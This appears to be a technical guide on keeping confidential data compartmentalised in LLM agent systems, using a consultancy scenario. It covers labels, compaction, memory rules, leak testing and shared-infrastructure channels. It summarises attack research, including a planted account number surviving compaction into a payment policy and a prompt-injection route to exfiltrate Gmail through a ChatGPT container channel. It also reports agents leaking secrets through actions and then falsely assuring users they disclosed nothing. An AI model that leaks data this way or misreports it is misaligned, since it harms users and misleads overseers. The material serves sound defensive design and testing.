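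The Prudentia system tells the planner about the labels and policies so the planner can avoid blocked actions. Before opening a variable, the planner has to explain why it needs the contents and what it will do next. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the agent that always asks. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

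Part of this saving comes from endorsement, in which a person marks untrusted data as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out the equivalent for confidential data. Whether a disclosure is proper depends on the recipient and the situation, so the user has to approve each call instead of lifting the restriction for all later calls. Pia could endorse a client's task list for a whole session, but she would still have to approve each note to Ana.

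No people took part in these tests. The researchers counted the requests in tasks the agent completed and assumed a person would approve them all. They found fewer interruptions, but the tests didn't measure whether people catch more bad releases when they have fewer requests to review.

The harness can ask for fewer approvals without weakening the check by grouping the calls that carry out one decision. For example, Pia would approve an agenda once for three named recipients. Each approval request should show the exact text, the people who could read it and the source that caused the block. In the PixelLeak cases, a prompt to "create repository `pr-assets`" would have looked routine, but a warning that anyone on the internet could see a customer's billing records would have given the developer a reason to refuse.

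## Keeping restrictions attached to summaries and stored memory

The admission and release checks both compare labels, so they work only while every piece of text has the right label. But agents keep rewriting text, and the new text has no label of its own. When a session outgrows the context window, the harness has a model replace the older messages with a summary (compaction). Agents also save notes for later sessions, record users' preferences and write files that other agents open. The new text may not include the client's name or anything else that shows where it came from.

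### One Arden figure on its way to Ben

Suppose Ana's agent opens Arden's pricing file, which gives €40 as the planned launch price. Only Ana and Pia may read the file, so the correct label for the figure is {Ana, Pia}. That label should stay the same however often the agent rewrites the figure.

| Stage | What the text looks like | Evidence for the label | How the label gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
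| Conversation | "Arden will launch at €40" | The file's reader set and the saved copy of the context | The harness stores the reply as chat history, with no link to the file |
| Summary | "Launch price settled at €40" | The labels of the messages the model summarised | The harness drops those messages and inserts the summary as an ordinary message |
| Stored note | "The team prefers about €40 for mid-range launches" | Links from the note to the summary, and from the summary to the file | The agent saves the note as a general lesson for the whole firm |
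| Ben's request | "Comparable launches come in near €40" | The label on the note | The harness treats a note without a label as public |

A month later, Ben asks what Birch should charge for a competing product. If the note still has its label, the admission check leaves it out because Ben isn't in {Ana, Pia}. If the label is gone, the note enters his context and the agent may suggest €38. The release check passes too, since nothing in the context has a label that excludes Ben. A search for the client's name wouldn't catch this, because "Arden" disappeared at the second stage. The harness should therefore refuse to load stored text that has no label.

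### The safe default

The safe default is to apply the intersection rule to saved text as well. A summary or note then inherits the combined restrictions of everything the model read when writing it, including material the model doesn't seem to have used. The restrictions remain even if the text no longer contains any figure from the restricted file.

In a session without memory, label creep ends when the session does, but stored text carries it into later sessions. Suppose that during Pia's joint session, after reading both clients' files, the agent saves a tip about running workshops. Only Pia may read the tip. If her agent opens it next week while preparing a workshop with Ana, that session and every note the agent saves from then on are also restricted to {Pia}. A nightly job that merged all the firm's notes in one model call would produce a summary that only Pia could read. If the firm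 also had a client whose files were closed to Pia, nobody could read the summary.

### What compaction did to permissions

In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested how compaction affects which tool calls an agent is authorized to make. They used Progent, a system in which a model reads the user's request and writes a policy listing the permitted tools and the limits on their arguments. Software then enforces the policy.

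Progent treats the latest user message as the request. But Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two coding agents, insert the compaction summary as a user message, and did so in all 1,108 automatic compactions that the researchers recorded. After compaction, Progent can therefore treat a model's summary of the conversation as the user's own words.

In the most revealing test, the user had already said whom to pay:

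1. The user gives the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says.
2. The notice, which an attacker wrote, states a different account number as plain data. It contains no instruction.
3. The harness compacts the session.
4. The user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

When Progent wrote its policy from the summary, the policy allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another. Policies written from the user's own words never allowed this payment. In a further run, an agent under the policy written from the summary completed the attacker's transfer in 33 of 80 cases.

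Some warnings did survive compaction. Two recent models flagged the attacker's account in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it when it had arrived as part of an instruction, but they mostly didn't flag it when it had arrived as data. The researchers also examined summaries written with prompts from commercial and open-source products. When these summaries kept the attacker's account or address, the resulting policy named it in 7 of 230 cases where the summary contained a warning word, and in 349 of 536 where it didn't. Adding one warning sentence to otherwise identical summaries lowered the rate from 61% to 39%, so the warning itself accounts for part of the difference.

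Leaving the account number out of the summary didn't always restore the restriction. Policies written from these summaries never named the account, but 78 of the 410 banking policies still allowed the transfer because they didn't limit who could receive it.

Fei and colleagues also prove that software can't solve this by reading the text more carefully. Let P_L be the probability distribution of everything the system reads when a legitimate source wrote a given record, and P_A the distribution when an attacker wrote it. Let p_L and p_A be the chances that the system then accepts the value in the record. If the system sees only text,

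p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If the attacker imitates real records perfectly, the distance is zero and the system accepts forged values exactly as often as real ones.

Their remedy gives the agent and the policy writer different inputs. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and copies the message unchanged across compaction. The policy writer receives all of these messages in order, or nothing if a check fails, while the agent still reads the summary. In 40 episodes with attacks, no attack succeeded while the agent read the summary. OpenAI has made a related change to Codex, whose reviewer now attributes summaries to the assistant. When the researchers added a false payment request to summaries, the reviewer approved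 5 of 33 attacker calls before the change and none afterwards.

### What those results mean for confidentiality

None of these tests measured whether an agent disclosed information to the wrong person, and the remedy doesn't restrict what the agent reads. If the summary contains Arden's €40, the agent can still repeat that amount to anyone it is allowed to message.

The study suggests that confidential figures will often survive compaction. Claude Code's built-in prompts instruct the model to keep names, numbers and dates exactly, and its summaries kept the attacker's account number in 19 of 20 live sessions. A confidential price would probably survive just as well.

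The reasoning behind the theorem also applies to software that labels text by reading it. "Launch price: €40" could come from a press release or from Arden's confidential file. Software given only those words must label them the same way in both cases, so the label has to come from the harness's record of what the model read. Asking the model to write "confidential" in the summary may help other models handle it carefully, but the next compaction can remove that warning.

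### Rules for writing and sharing memories

In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, Liu extends the audience rule to text that an agent derives from other memories. Ordinary code records which items each summary or note was made from, and the model can't choose or change those records. The system then handles the new text in one of four ways:

- **Partition.** If the material can stay separate, the system stores one item for each source audience.
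- **Intersection.** If it can't, the new item gets the intersection of its sources' audiences.
- **Grant.** An authorised person can open one item to one additional audience. The original audience stays the same.
- **Suppression.** If the system doesn't know all the sources, it doesn't store the item, or it stores it where no context can use it.

Grants are narrower than they may look. Suppose the note about €40 has the audience {Ana, Pia}, and Arden agrees that Pia may discuss it with Ben. The grant adds {Ben, Pia} as a second audience. The note may now enter a conversation between Ben and Pia, but not one among all three, because neither set contains everyone present. Let V(C) be the current viewers of conversation C. Memory m may enter at time t only if m and all its sources are still valid and

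V(C) ⊆ A for at least one authorised audience A of m.

A grant on a note doesn't carry over to new summaries of it. If Ben could see the note only through the grant, the system won't store a summary of it for him, because the summary might outlast the grant.

Liu built two stores that follow these rules and tested them on the 10,000 synthetic histories described earlier. None of the 200,000 contexts the stores assembled contained a forbidden item. A search without audience labels put forbidden items into 82% of its 100,000 contexts. As in Liu's earlier scenarios, the stores' result mainly shows that the code follows the rules.

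There is much less evidence on derived text. Intersection kept the derived item available in all eight matched cases, while suppressing all derived items kept it available in none. When Liu added the rules to an existing agent's memory system, the agent wrongly declined to answer in all five attempts at a scenario that tested intersection. Liu's intersections are never empty, because they always include the agent's owner. Without such an owner, the consultancy would sometimes produce notes that nobody is allowed to read.

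### Storing results that the planner can't read

Girrens and Wang's SPA, a design for agents that keep data between requests, stores each result with a label and a short description. For every new request, a planning model reads the descriptions and writes a complete plan before any tool runs. Software checks how labels would flow through the plan and rejects it if data would reach a tool that isn't allowed to receive it. The software loads the stored values, each with its original label, only after the plan passes this check. If a step summarises a stored value, a separate model with no tools writes the summary, which inherits the combined restrictions of its inputs.

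If Ana's agent stores Arden's launch price this way, a later planner can use "the launch price" in a memo to Pia without receiving the €40 figure. If a plan for Ben included displaying the price, and the firm had set the display policy to exclude Arden's data, SPA would replace the price with a redaction marker.

Descriptions of stored results need protection too. SPA gives the planner records of earlier requests and the purpose of each stored result, and it assumes a trusted user. At the consultancy, Ben would learn that a spring launch exists from an entry called "Arden's spring launch price". The harness would have to filter descriptions by reader set before passing them to the planner.

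Girrens and Wang tested SPA by splitting the 97 AgentDojo tasks into conversations of two to five requests. With label checks on, later plans retrieved the right stored result 89.9% of the time when an earlier request had saved one, and 73.4% when failures to save also counted as misses. Hiding the stored values from the planner reduced usefulness only slightly. Without label checks, agents completed 62.5% of tasks when the planner saw only descriptions and 65.9% when it also saw the values.

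The label checks cut task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%. Most of the loss came from rules that stop untrusted data from entering sensitive tool calls, so a system that enforced only confidentiality might complete more tasks. Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with the checks and 0.3% without them. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack they used only weakly tests threats that lie dormant in memory, so the low rates are weak evidence about delayed leaks.

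### Finding a flow after the session has ended

If text has lost its label, an audit may still find where it came from. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which uses an agent's logs to trace text back to its source. In one example, which closely resembles the consultancy's problem, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast in one session, retrieves it days later and puts the figure in an operations report.

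NeuroTaint saves a record of the source with each memory and reloads that record when the agent retrieves the memory. When the agent later sends or writes something, NeuroTaint checks the output for wording shared with the source, then for similar meaning. If it finds neither, it uses a language model to predict whether the agent would have made the same call with neutral text in place of the source. This last check can catch a memory that changed the agent's decision without appearing in the output, though it depends on the accuracy of the model's prediction.

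Cai and colleagues tested this on 400 scenarios they wrote for 20 agent frameworks. In 30 of the scenarios, data crossed from one session or agent to another. NeuroTaint found 28 of those flows, while the version of FIDES they used for comparison found 5. They attribute the gap partly to FIDES's labels disappearing when a session ends. A system that stored FIDES-style labels with its memories could find more of these flows.

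NeuroTaint wrongly reported a flow in all 14 scenarios where the output was on the same topic as the source but didn't come from it. Such cases would be common at the consultancy, because Arden and Birch compete in the same market and Ben's honest work could easily resemble Arden's files. NeuroTaint raised only one false alarm in 140 ordinary scenarios without a flow. It works after the fact, so it can help the firm find a leak and repair the missing label, but it can't stop Ben from reading the figure.

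### When a source is deleted or a reader loses access

Suppose Arden ends its contract and asks the firm to delete its data. The firm deletes the pricing file, but the summary in Ana's session and the note in the agent's memory still contain €40, and both remain usable without the file. Liu cites *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) for the observation that traces of deleted raw data remain in memory derived from it.

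Removing a reader causes a similar problem. If Ana leaves the Arden account, the firm changes the file's reader set from {Ana, Pia} to {Pia}. But a note the agent wrote last month still has the stored label {Ana, Pia}, so the admission check will keep letting her read it. SPA has this weakness too, because it restores the label a result had when the agent stored it.

Under Liu's rules, deleting or revoking an item also disables everything derived from it, including summaries of summaries, starting at the next model call. This works only if each memory is linked to all of its sources, and Liu hasn't evaluated this method. The text of a disabled item also stays on disk, which a contract may not allow. When someone loses access to one client but stays at the firm, the harness has to recalculate the label of every memory derived from that client's files.

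Disabling everything derived from a deleted document can destroy useful work. If a summary draws on fifty documents and the firm deletes one, the harness disables the whole summary. It can write a new one from the remaining forty-nine documents, but it should not ask a model to edit the old summary, because the model would read the deleted material and the new text would inherit that material's restrictions. The harness also cannot make Ana forget a figure she has already read.

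### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the context after each task | Only results that the agent saved or sent during the task | Lessons and preferences, so the agent has to read the files again |
| Write a separate summary for each scope | Each client's history, with its normal readers | Conclusions that depend on both clients' data |
| Trace each memory to its sources | Individual memories, and a way to find everything derived from a file | Protection wherever the tracing misses a source |
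| Rebuild summaries after a deletion or change of permission | Up-to-date content and labels | Computing time, and details whose original source is gone |

Discarding the context is the easiest remedy to verify, but it doesn't affect files and notes the agent has already written. When the harness instead keeps a separate summary for each client, it has to make one model call per client and give each call only the messages that came from that client's scope. If a single call reads Pia's whole joint session and writes both summaries, both have the label {Pia}. The harness also has to leave out the agent's own replies from the joint session, because the agent wrote them after reading both clients' files.

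Tracing a memory's sources is most useful for finding what to delete or rebuild. Using it to justify giving a memory more readers is riskier, because a missed source would expose the memory to the wrong people.

A fresh context for each task and one running summary per client would cover most of the consultancy's work. The agent can discard its notes from joint sessions unless Pia has a reason to keep them for herself. A lesson should enter the methods library only after someone with authority over the client's data approves its exact wording. The harness should also keep a link from the lesson to its sources, so the firm can find and review the lesson if the client later withdraws permission.

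## Testing a compartment and finding the channels left open

A missing label or filter rarely causes an error. The note about Arden's €40 would reach Ben inside an ordinary, helpful answer, and nobody would have reason to investigate. The consultancy therefore has to test for such leaks, preferably on a copy of the system with invented client data.

### The test procedure

1. List every path into and out of each context. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, name seven places where data can escape: final answers, messages between agents, tool arguments, tool results, shared memory, logs and stored files. The consultancy should add caches, error messages and every network service that the agent's code can reach. For each path, the tester records who can write to it, who can read from it and which check applies.
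2. Put a distinct marker in each scope. A marker is a random string, such as "BQ7-LARCH-20", that appears nowhere else. If Birch's file store, search index and stored memories each get their own marker, a stray marker also shows which store it came from. Models often drop odd strings when they rewrite text, so each scope needs an invented fact as well, such as a supplier that doesn't exist.
3. Inspect the exact text sent to the model. The tester works as Ana, then searches the saved copy of every context for Birch's markers. The harness must save that copy after the last piece of software has added its text.
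4. Probe outputs and tool calls. The tester gives the agent ordinary tasks, direct questions and documents with planted instructions, and searches every outgoing path for markers.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 after compaction and in new sessions. The tester should also remove someone from a reader set and check that old notes disappear from that person's contexts.

| Test | Failure it can detect | Failure it can miss |
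|---|---|---|
| List of paths | A path that has no check | A path nobody thought of |
| Markers in the text sent to the model | A missing filter, a wrong label, a cache that serves another user's data | A reworded fact, or a leak outside the context |
| Markers in outputs and tool calls | A missing release check, an unrecognised destination | A secret that affects the output without appearing in it |
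| Repeats after compaction and in new sessions | A summary or note that has lost its label | A flaw that appears only after a longer delay |
| Paired runs, described below | A secret's influence on wording, timing or actions | Secrets and tasks the tester didn't try |

Finding no Birch marker in Ana's context means little unless Arden's marker is there, because if both are missing, the search may not have run at all. The test should also use Birch records that rank highly for Ana's request, as Neo4j's guide recommends. Removing one filter on purpose is a good way to check whether the test reports the leak.

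Most of the probes in step 4 should be ordinary tasks. *AgentCIScope* (2026), a benchmark of privacy in agents, uses the kinds of everyday tasks that tend to draw out too much detail, and records the exact text of whatever the agents send or write. It deliberately never asks for the protected information.

Searching only the final answers would miss many leaks. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran teams of agents on five older models, including GPT-4o. Protected data appeared in the final answer in 27.2% of runs. Including messages between agents and shared memory raised the figure to 68.9%, so about three in five of the leaking runs had no protected data in the final answer. Their standard is strict because it counts unnecessary sharing between agents of the same organisation as a leak. At the consultancy, an internal message is a leak only if the receiving context has readers who aren't allowed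 to see the data.

Runs that fail for unrelated reasons can make a system look safe. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, found that a benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0% for runs in which the model server had rejected every request. They count such runs as a third outcome, neither safe nor unsafe. A defence can also lower the attack success rate by making an agent passive. One defence had its largest effect on an agent that called no tool in 69% of the attacks the defence stopped.

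### Running the same task with two secrets

Markers reveal data that moves from one place to another. To find out whether Birch's plan influences what Ana sees in any other way, the tester has to change the plan and look for a difference:

1. Make two copies of the test system that differ in one Birch file. In one copy, Birch will cut its prices in March. In the other, it will leave them alone.
2. Run the same task as Ana in both copies, with the same model, settings, tool order and starting memory.
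3. Compare the text the harness sends to the model in each copy.
4. Record everything Ana could observe: the wording and length of the reply, the time it takes, any refusal or error, the number of search results and the actions the agent chooses, including the choice to do nothing.
5. Repeat the pair many times in random order, and test whether the two sets of observations differ.

With an external boundary, most of the evidence comes from step 3. The two texts should match character for character, apart from details such as the time of day. Any other difference is a leak, which the tester can find without interpreting the replies. If the texts match, Birch's plan can't have reached the model through its context, and any difference between the replies must come from chance, the harness or the infrastructure.

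Step 5 needs care because a model's replies vary even when nothing changes. Bounite and Iklassov measure this variation by rerunning the system in the same state, and treat a difference as meaningful only if it exceeds that level. They also warn against simply counting how often paired runs disagree. Suppose again that the agent advises Ana to delay her launch in 60% of sessions with the price cut in the system and 50% without it. The chance that a pair of runs disagrees is

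0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Two runs without the price cut also give different advice half the time, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the tester has to compare how often each kind of advice occurs with and without the cut. The tester needs about 390 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% at the 5% significance level.

Irrelevant settings can produce a false alarm. Bounite and Iklassov changed only the seed Python uses to arrange certain collections. This altered the order in which an agent saw its tools, and up to 17% of its test outcomes changed. The overall attack success rate moved by at most 5 percentage points because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. If the two copies of the consultancy's system listed their tools in different orders, the tester could wrongly blame Birch's file.

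The tester can train a classifier on whole replies to guess which secret was in the system, then try it on replies it hasn't seen. Fairoze and colleagues' decoders are classifiers of this kind. Accuracy reliably above 50% shows that a channel exists, while 50% shows only that this classifier found none in these tasks.

Some influence is legitimate. If policy lets Ana receive Birch's planned price change as one of five ranges, two plans in different ranges should produce different answers. *AgentSecBench* (2026) defines a form of noninterference that allows for permitted leakage, though it does so for prompt injection. The consultancy can apply the same idea by choosing two plans in the same range, such as cuts of 6% and 9% in a range from 5% to 10%, and checking that everything Ana sees stays the same.

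### Why searching the text isn't enough

A judge that searches each reply for the secret can't test noninterference, which concerns whether the agent would have replied differently with another secret. Testing that requires comparing runs with different secrets.

A reply can also reveal a secret by leaving it out, as in the example of the missing digit. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes a test in which a model called MiMo received a list of short strings, one of which matched part of a code it was protecting. In some replies, it repeated every string except that one and explained that the missing item overlapped with confidential information. A search for the protected string would not flag those replies.

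Agents also reveal secrets through their actions. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that browse the web for a user. In one task, the user has told the agent not to give any website personal details. The agent reads on one website that the user belongs to a trade union, then registers the user for an event on another. The second site offers registration through the union or without any organisation, and both options complete the task.

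The researchers varied the secret and also ran the second task without it, so that they could separate the secret's influence from a fixed preference for one option. With S as the secret, O as the action the second site observes and V as everything else the site already knows, a channel exists if

Pr(O = o | S = s, V = v) ≠ Pr(O = o | S = s′, V = v)

for some action o and two secrets s and s′, one of which may be "no secret".

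Across six models and 9,760 sessions, agents that held a secret took the matching action 61.1% of the time, and 90.3% of the time when the secret was the user's affiliation. In 34.5% of the leaking sessions, the agent's final response falsely assured the user that it had disclosed nothing, so a judge reading only that response could have missed the leak. These rates apply to pages that offer an option for each possible secret, which many real sites don't. In every case, the agent still had the secret in its context when it reached the second site, which starting a fresh context would have prevented.

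*SINGED* (2026) proves that if a safe run and a compromised run produce the same output for the same request, any evaluator that sees only the request, the input and the output must score them alike. A more capable evaluator doesn't help, because the evidence is in the tool calls and other actions that it can't see.

### Separate contexts on shared infrastructure

Separate contexts can still rely on shared machines and services. ChatGPT runs code in containers, which are small, isolated computing environments. Containers from different accounts can't contact each other directly. *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, a report of 8 September 2026 from a security company's research arm, Check Point Research, described a covert channel between them.

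The containers had no direct internet access, so OpenAI let them download software packages through an internal service. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, any container could attach text to an item in that service, and a container from another account could read that text. In Check Point's demonstration, a victim's session fetched email from a connected Gmail account and passed it to another account while answering an ordinary question.

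To expose mail through the channel, an attacker first needed the victim's session to take in a planted instruction, for example from a shared conversation. The session could then reach only what the victim had already connected. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) reports that a small "Talked to Gmail" label appeared after the session had read the mail. OpenAI confirmed that it had decommissioned the service involved, and eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) adds that the channel had already closed when Check Point completed its report.

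Months earlier, Check Point had found another overlooked path in the same part of ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (Check Point Research, 2026) describes this path, which led from the supposedly isolated environment to the public internet. Both cases show why a builder can't list the paths from design documents alone. The tester should also check from inside each container which services that container can reach, and whether a marker left in one of those services can be read from another scope.

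Files can connect the stages of an automated workflow in the same way. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports tests by Elad Meged of Novee Security on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. When several stages of an OpenAI Codex workflow shared a workspace, a later stage treated what an earlier one had written there as trusted. The sandbox protected a list of known paths based on assumptions about what needed protecting.

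Meged sells automated security testing, so he has an interest in such findings, but his advice is useful for the first step of the procedure. He recommends tracing everything an agent writes or can influence to any later stage that has different privileges. At the consultancy, that would include a folder where Ben's agent leaves drafts and from which a nightly job collects material for the methods library.

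Prompt caches are harder to notice because they don't change the text. When two requests begin with the same words, a provider can reuse its earlier calculations for that part and reply sooner. If users share a cache, an unusually fast reply suggests that somebody else recently sent the same opening. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* by comparing response times for new prompts with those for prompts whose opening another user had just sent. In September and October 2024, they detected caching at 8 of 17 providers, 7 of which shared a cache across all customers. At least five providers made changes after hearing of the results.

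Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested three providers in late 2025 and found no sharing of cached text between accounts that connected directly. Sharing reappeared when the same requests went through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers under its own credentials, so the providers treated all its customers as one organisation. All the tested requests from a second account reused the first account's cached text at Groq, and 4.8% did at OpenAI. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider credentials.

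The consultancy could recreate the problem by sending everyone's requests through one company account. If the provider keeps one cache per organisation, Ana's and Ben's sessions would share it. Ana would have to guess the opening of a prompt to learn anything, which is hard for long files but easier for a standard form with one blank. Separate provider accounts for the two clients would close this channel if the provider keeps their caches apart.

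Timing tests can also mislead. In one of Fahey's tests, replies that used the cache took longer on average than those that didn't. A provider's report of how much text came from its cache, if available, is better evidence than timing alone.

### What zero observed leaks means

Suppose each test has the same chance p of revealing a leak and the tests are independent. The chance that n tests reveal none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

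p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Kravchenko and colleagues saw no successful attack in 1,320 trials, which gives a bound of about 0.23%. But the trials consisted of 44 task designs run 30 times each, and runs of the same design tend to succeed or fail together. If only the designs count as independent, n is 44 and the bound is about 6.6%. This second bound is on the chance that a new design of the same kind would produce at least one leak in 30 runs.

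The right figure depends on how strongly repeats of a design resemble one another. With a correlation of ρ between them, a standard approximation for the effective number of trials is

1,320 / (1 + 29ρ).

A correlation of ρ = 0.1 gives about 338 effective trials and a bound of 0.9%. A test with no observed leaks provides no data for estimating ρ, so a cautious reviewer should use the 6.6% bound.

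Neither bound covers an attacker who adapts, because both assume that future attempts resemble the tests. Such an attacker looks for attempts that the tests left out. If one wording in 10,000 gets past the checks, a test with 1,320 random wordings would miss it 88% of the time (0.9999^1,320), but an attacker who finds it can use it in every later attempt.

Defences also give attackers information. Meged told Help Net Security that he learned from each of Anthropic's patches where to look next, and that by the final round he was recovering secrets through a channel that none of the earlier fixes had closed. The instructions that Shim and colleagues tested withstood an automated search but failed against new kinds of request. A firm that expects determined attackers should give skilled testers the design documents and let them change their approach after each failure. The test report should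 state how long they tried and what they had access to.

### Evidence a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer who didn't build the system should ask for the following:

- Context records, meaning the harness's saved copies of what it sent to the model, for sessions that the reviewer chooses, including some after compaction.
- The label rules, with the contract or policy behind each reader set. They should state how labels combine, who can change them and what the harness does with an item that has none.
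- Declassification logs that show who approved which exact text, for which recipients and under what authority. They should include refusals, since a log with thousands of approvals and no refusals suggests that nobody is reading the requests.
- Blocked-task rates for each scope, with the reason for each block and how someone cleared it. A rate near zero may mean that a check isn't running. A high one gives staff a reason to paste files into other tools.
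- Results on benign work from the same version and settings as the leak tests, with failed runs counted separately. In one pair of checks, Kravchenko and colleagues' system withheld all 30 unauthorised deliveries but completed only 24 of 30 authorised ones. The six failures were harmless, such as a reply sent by the wrong route, but a reviewer who saw only the first figure wouldn't know about them.
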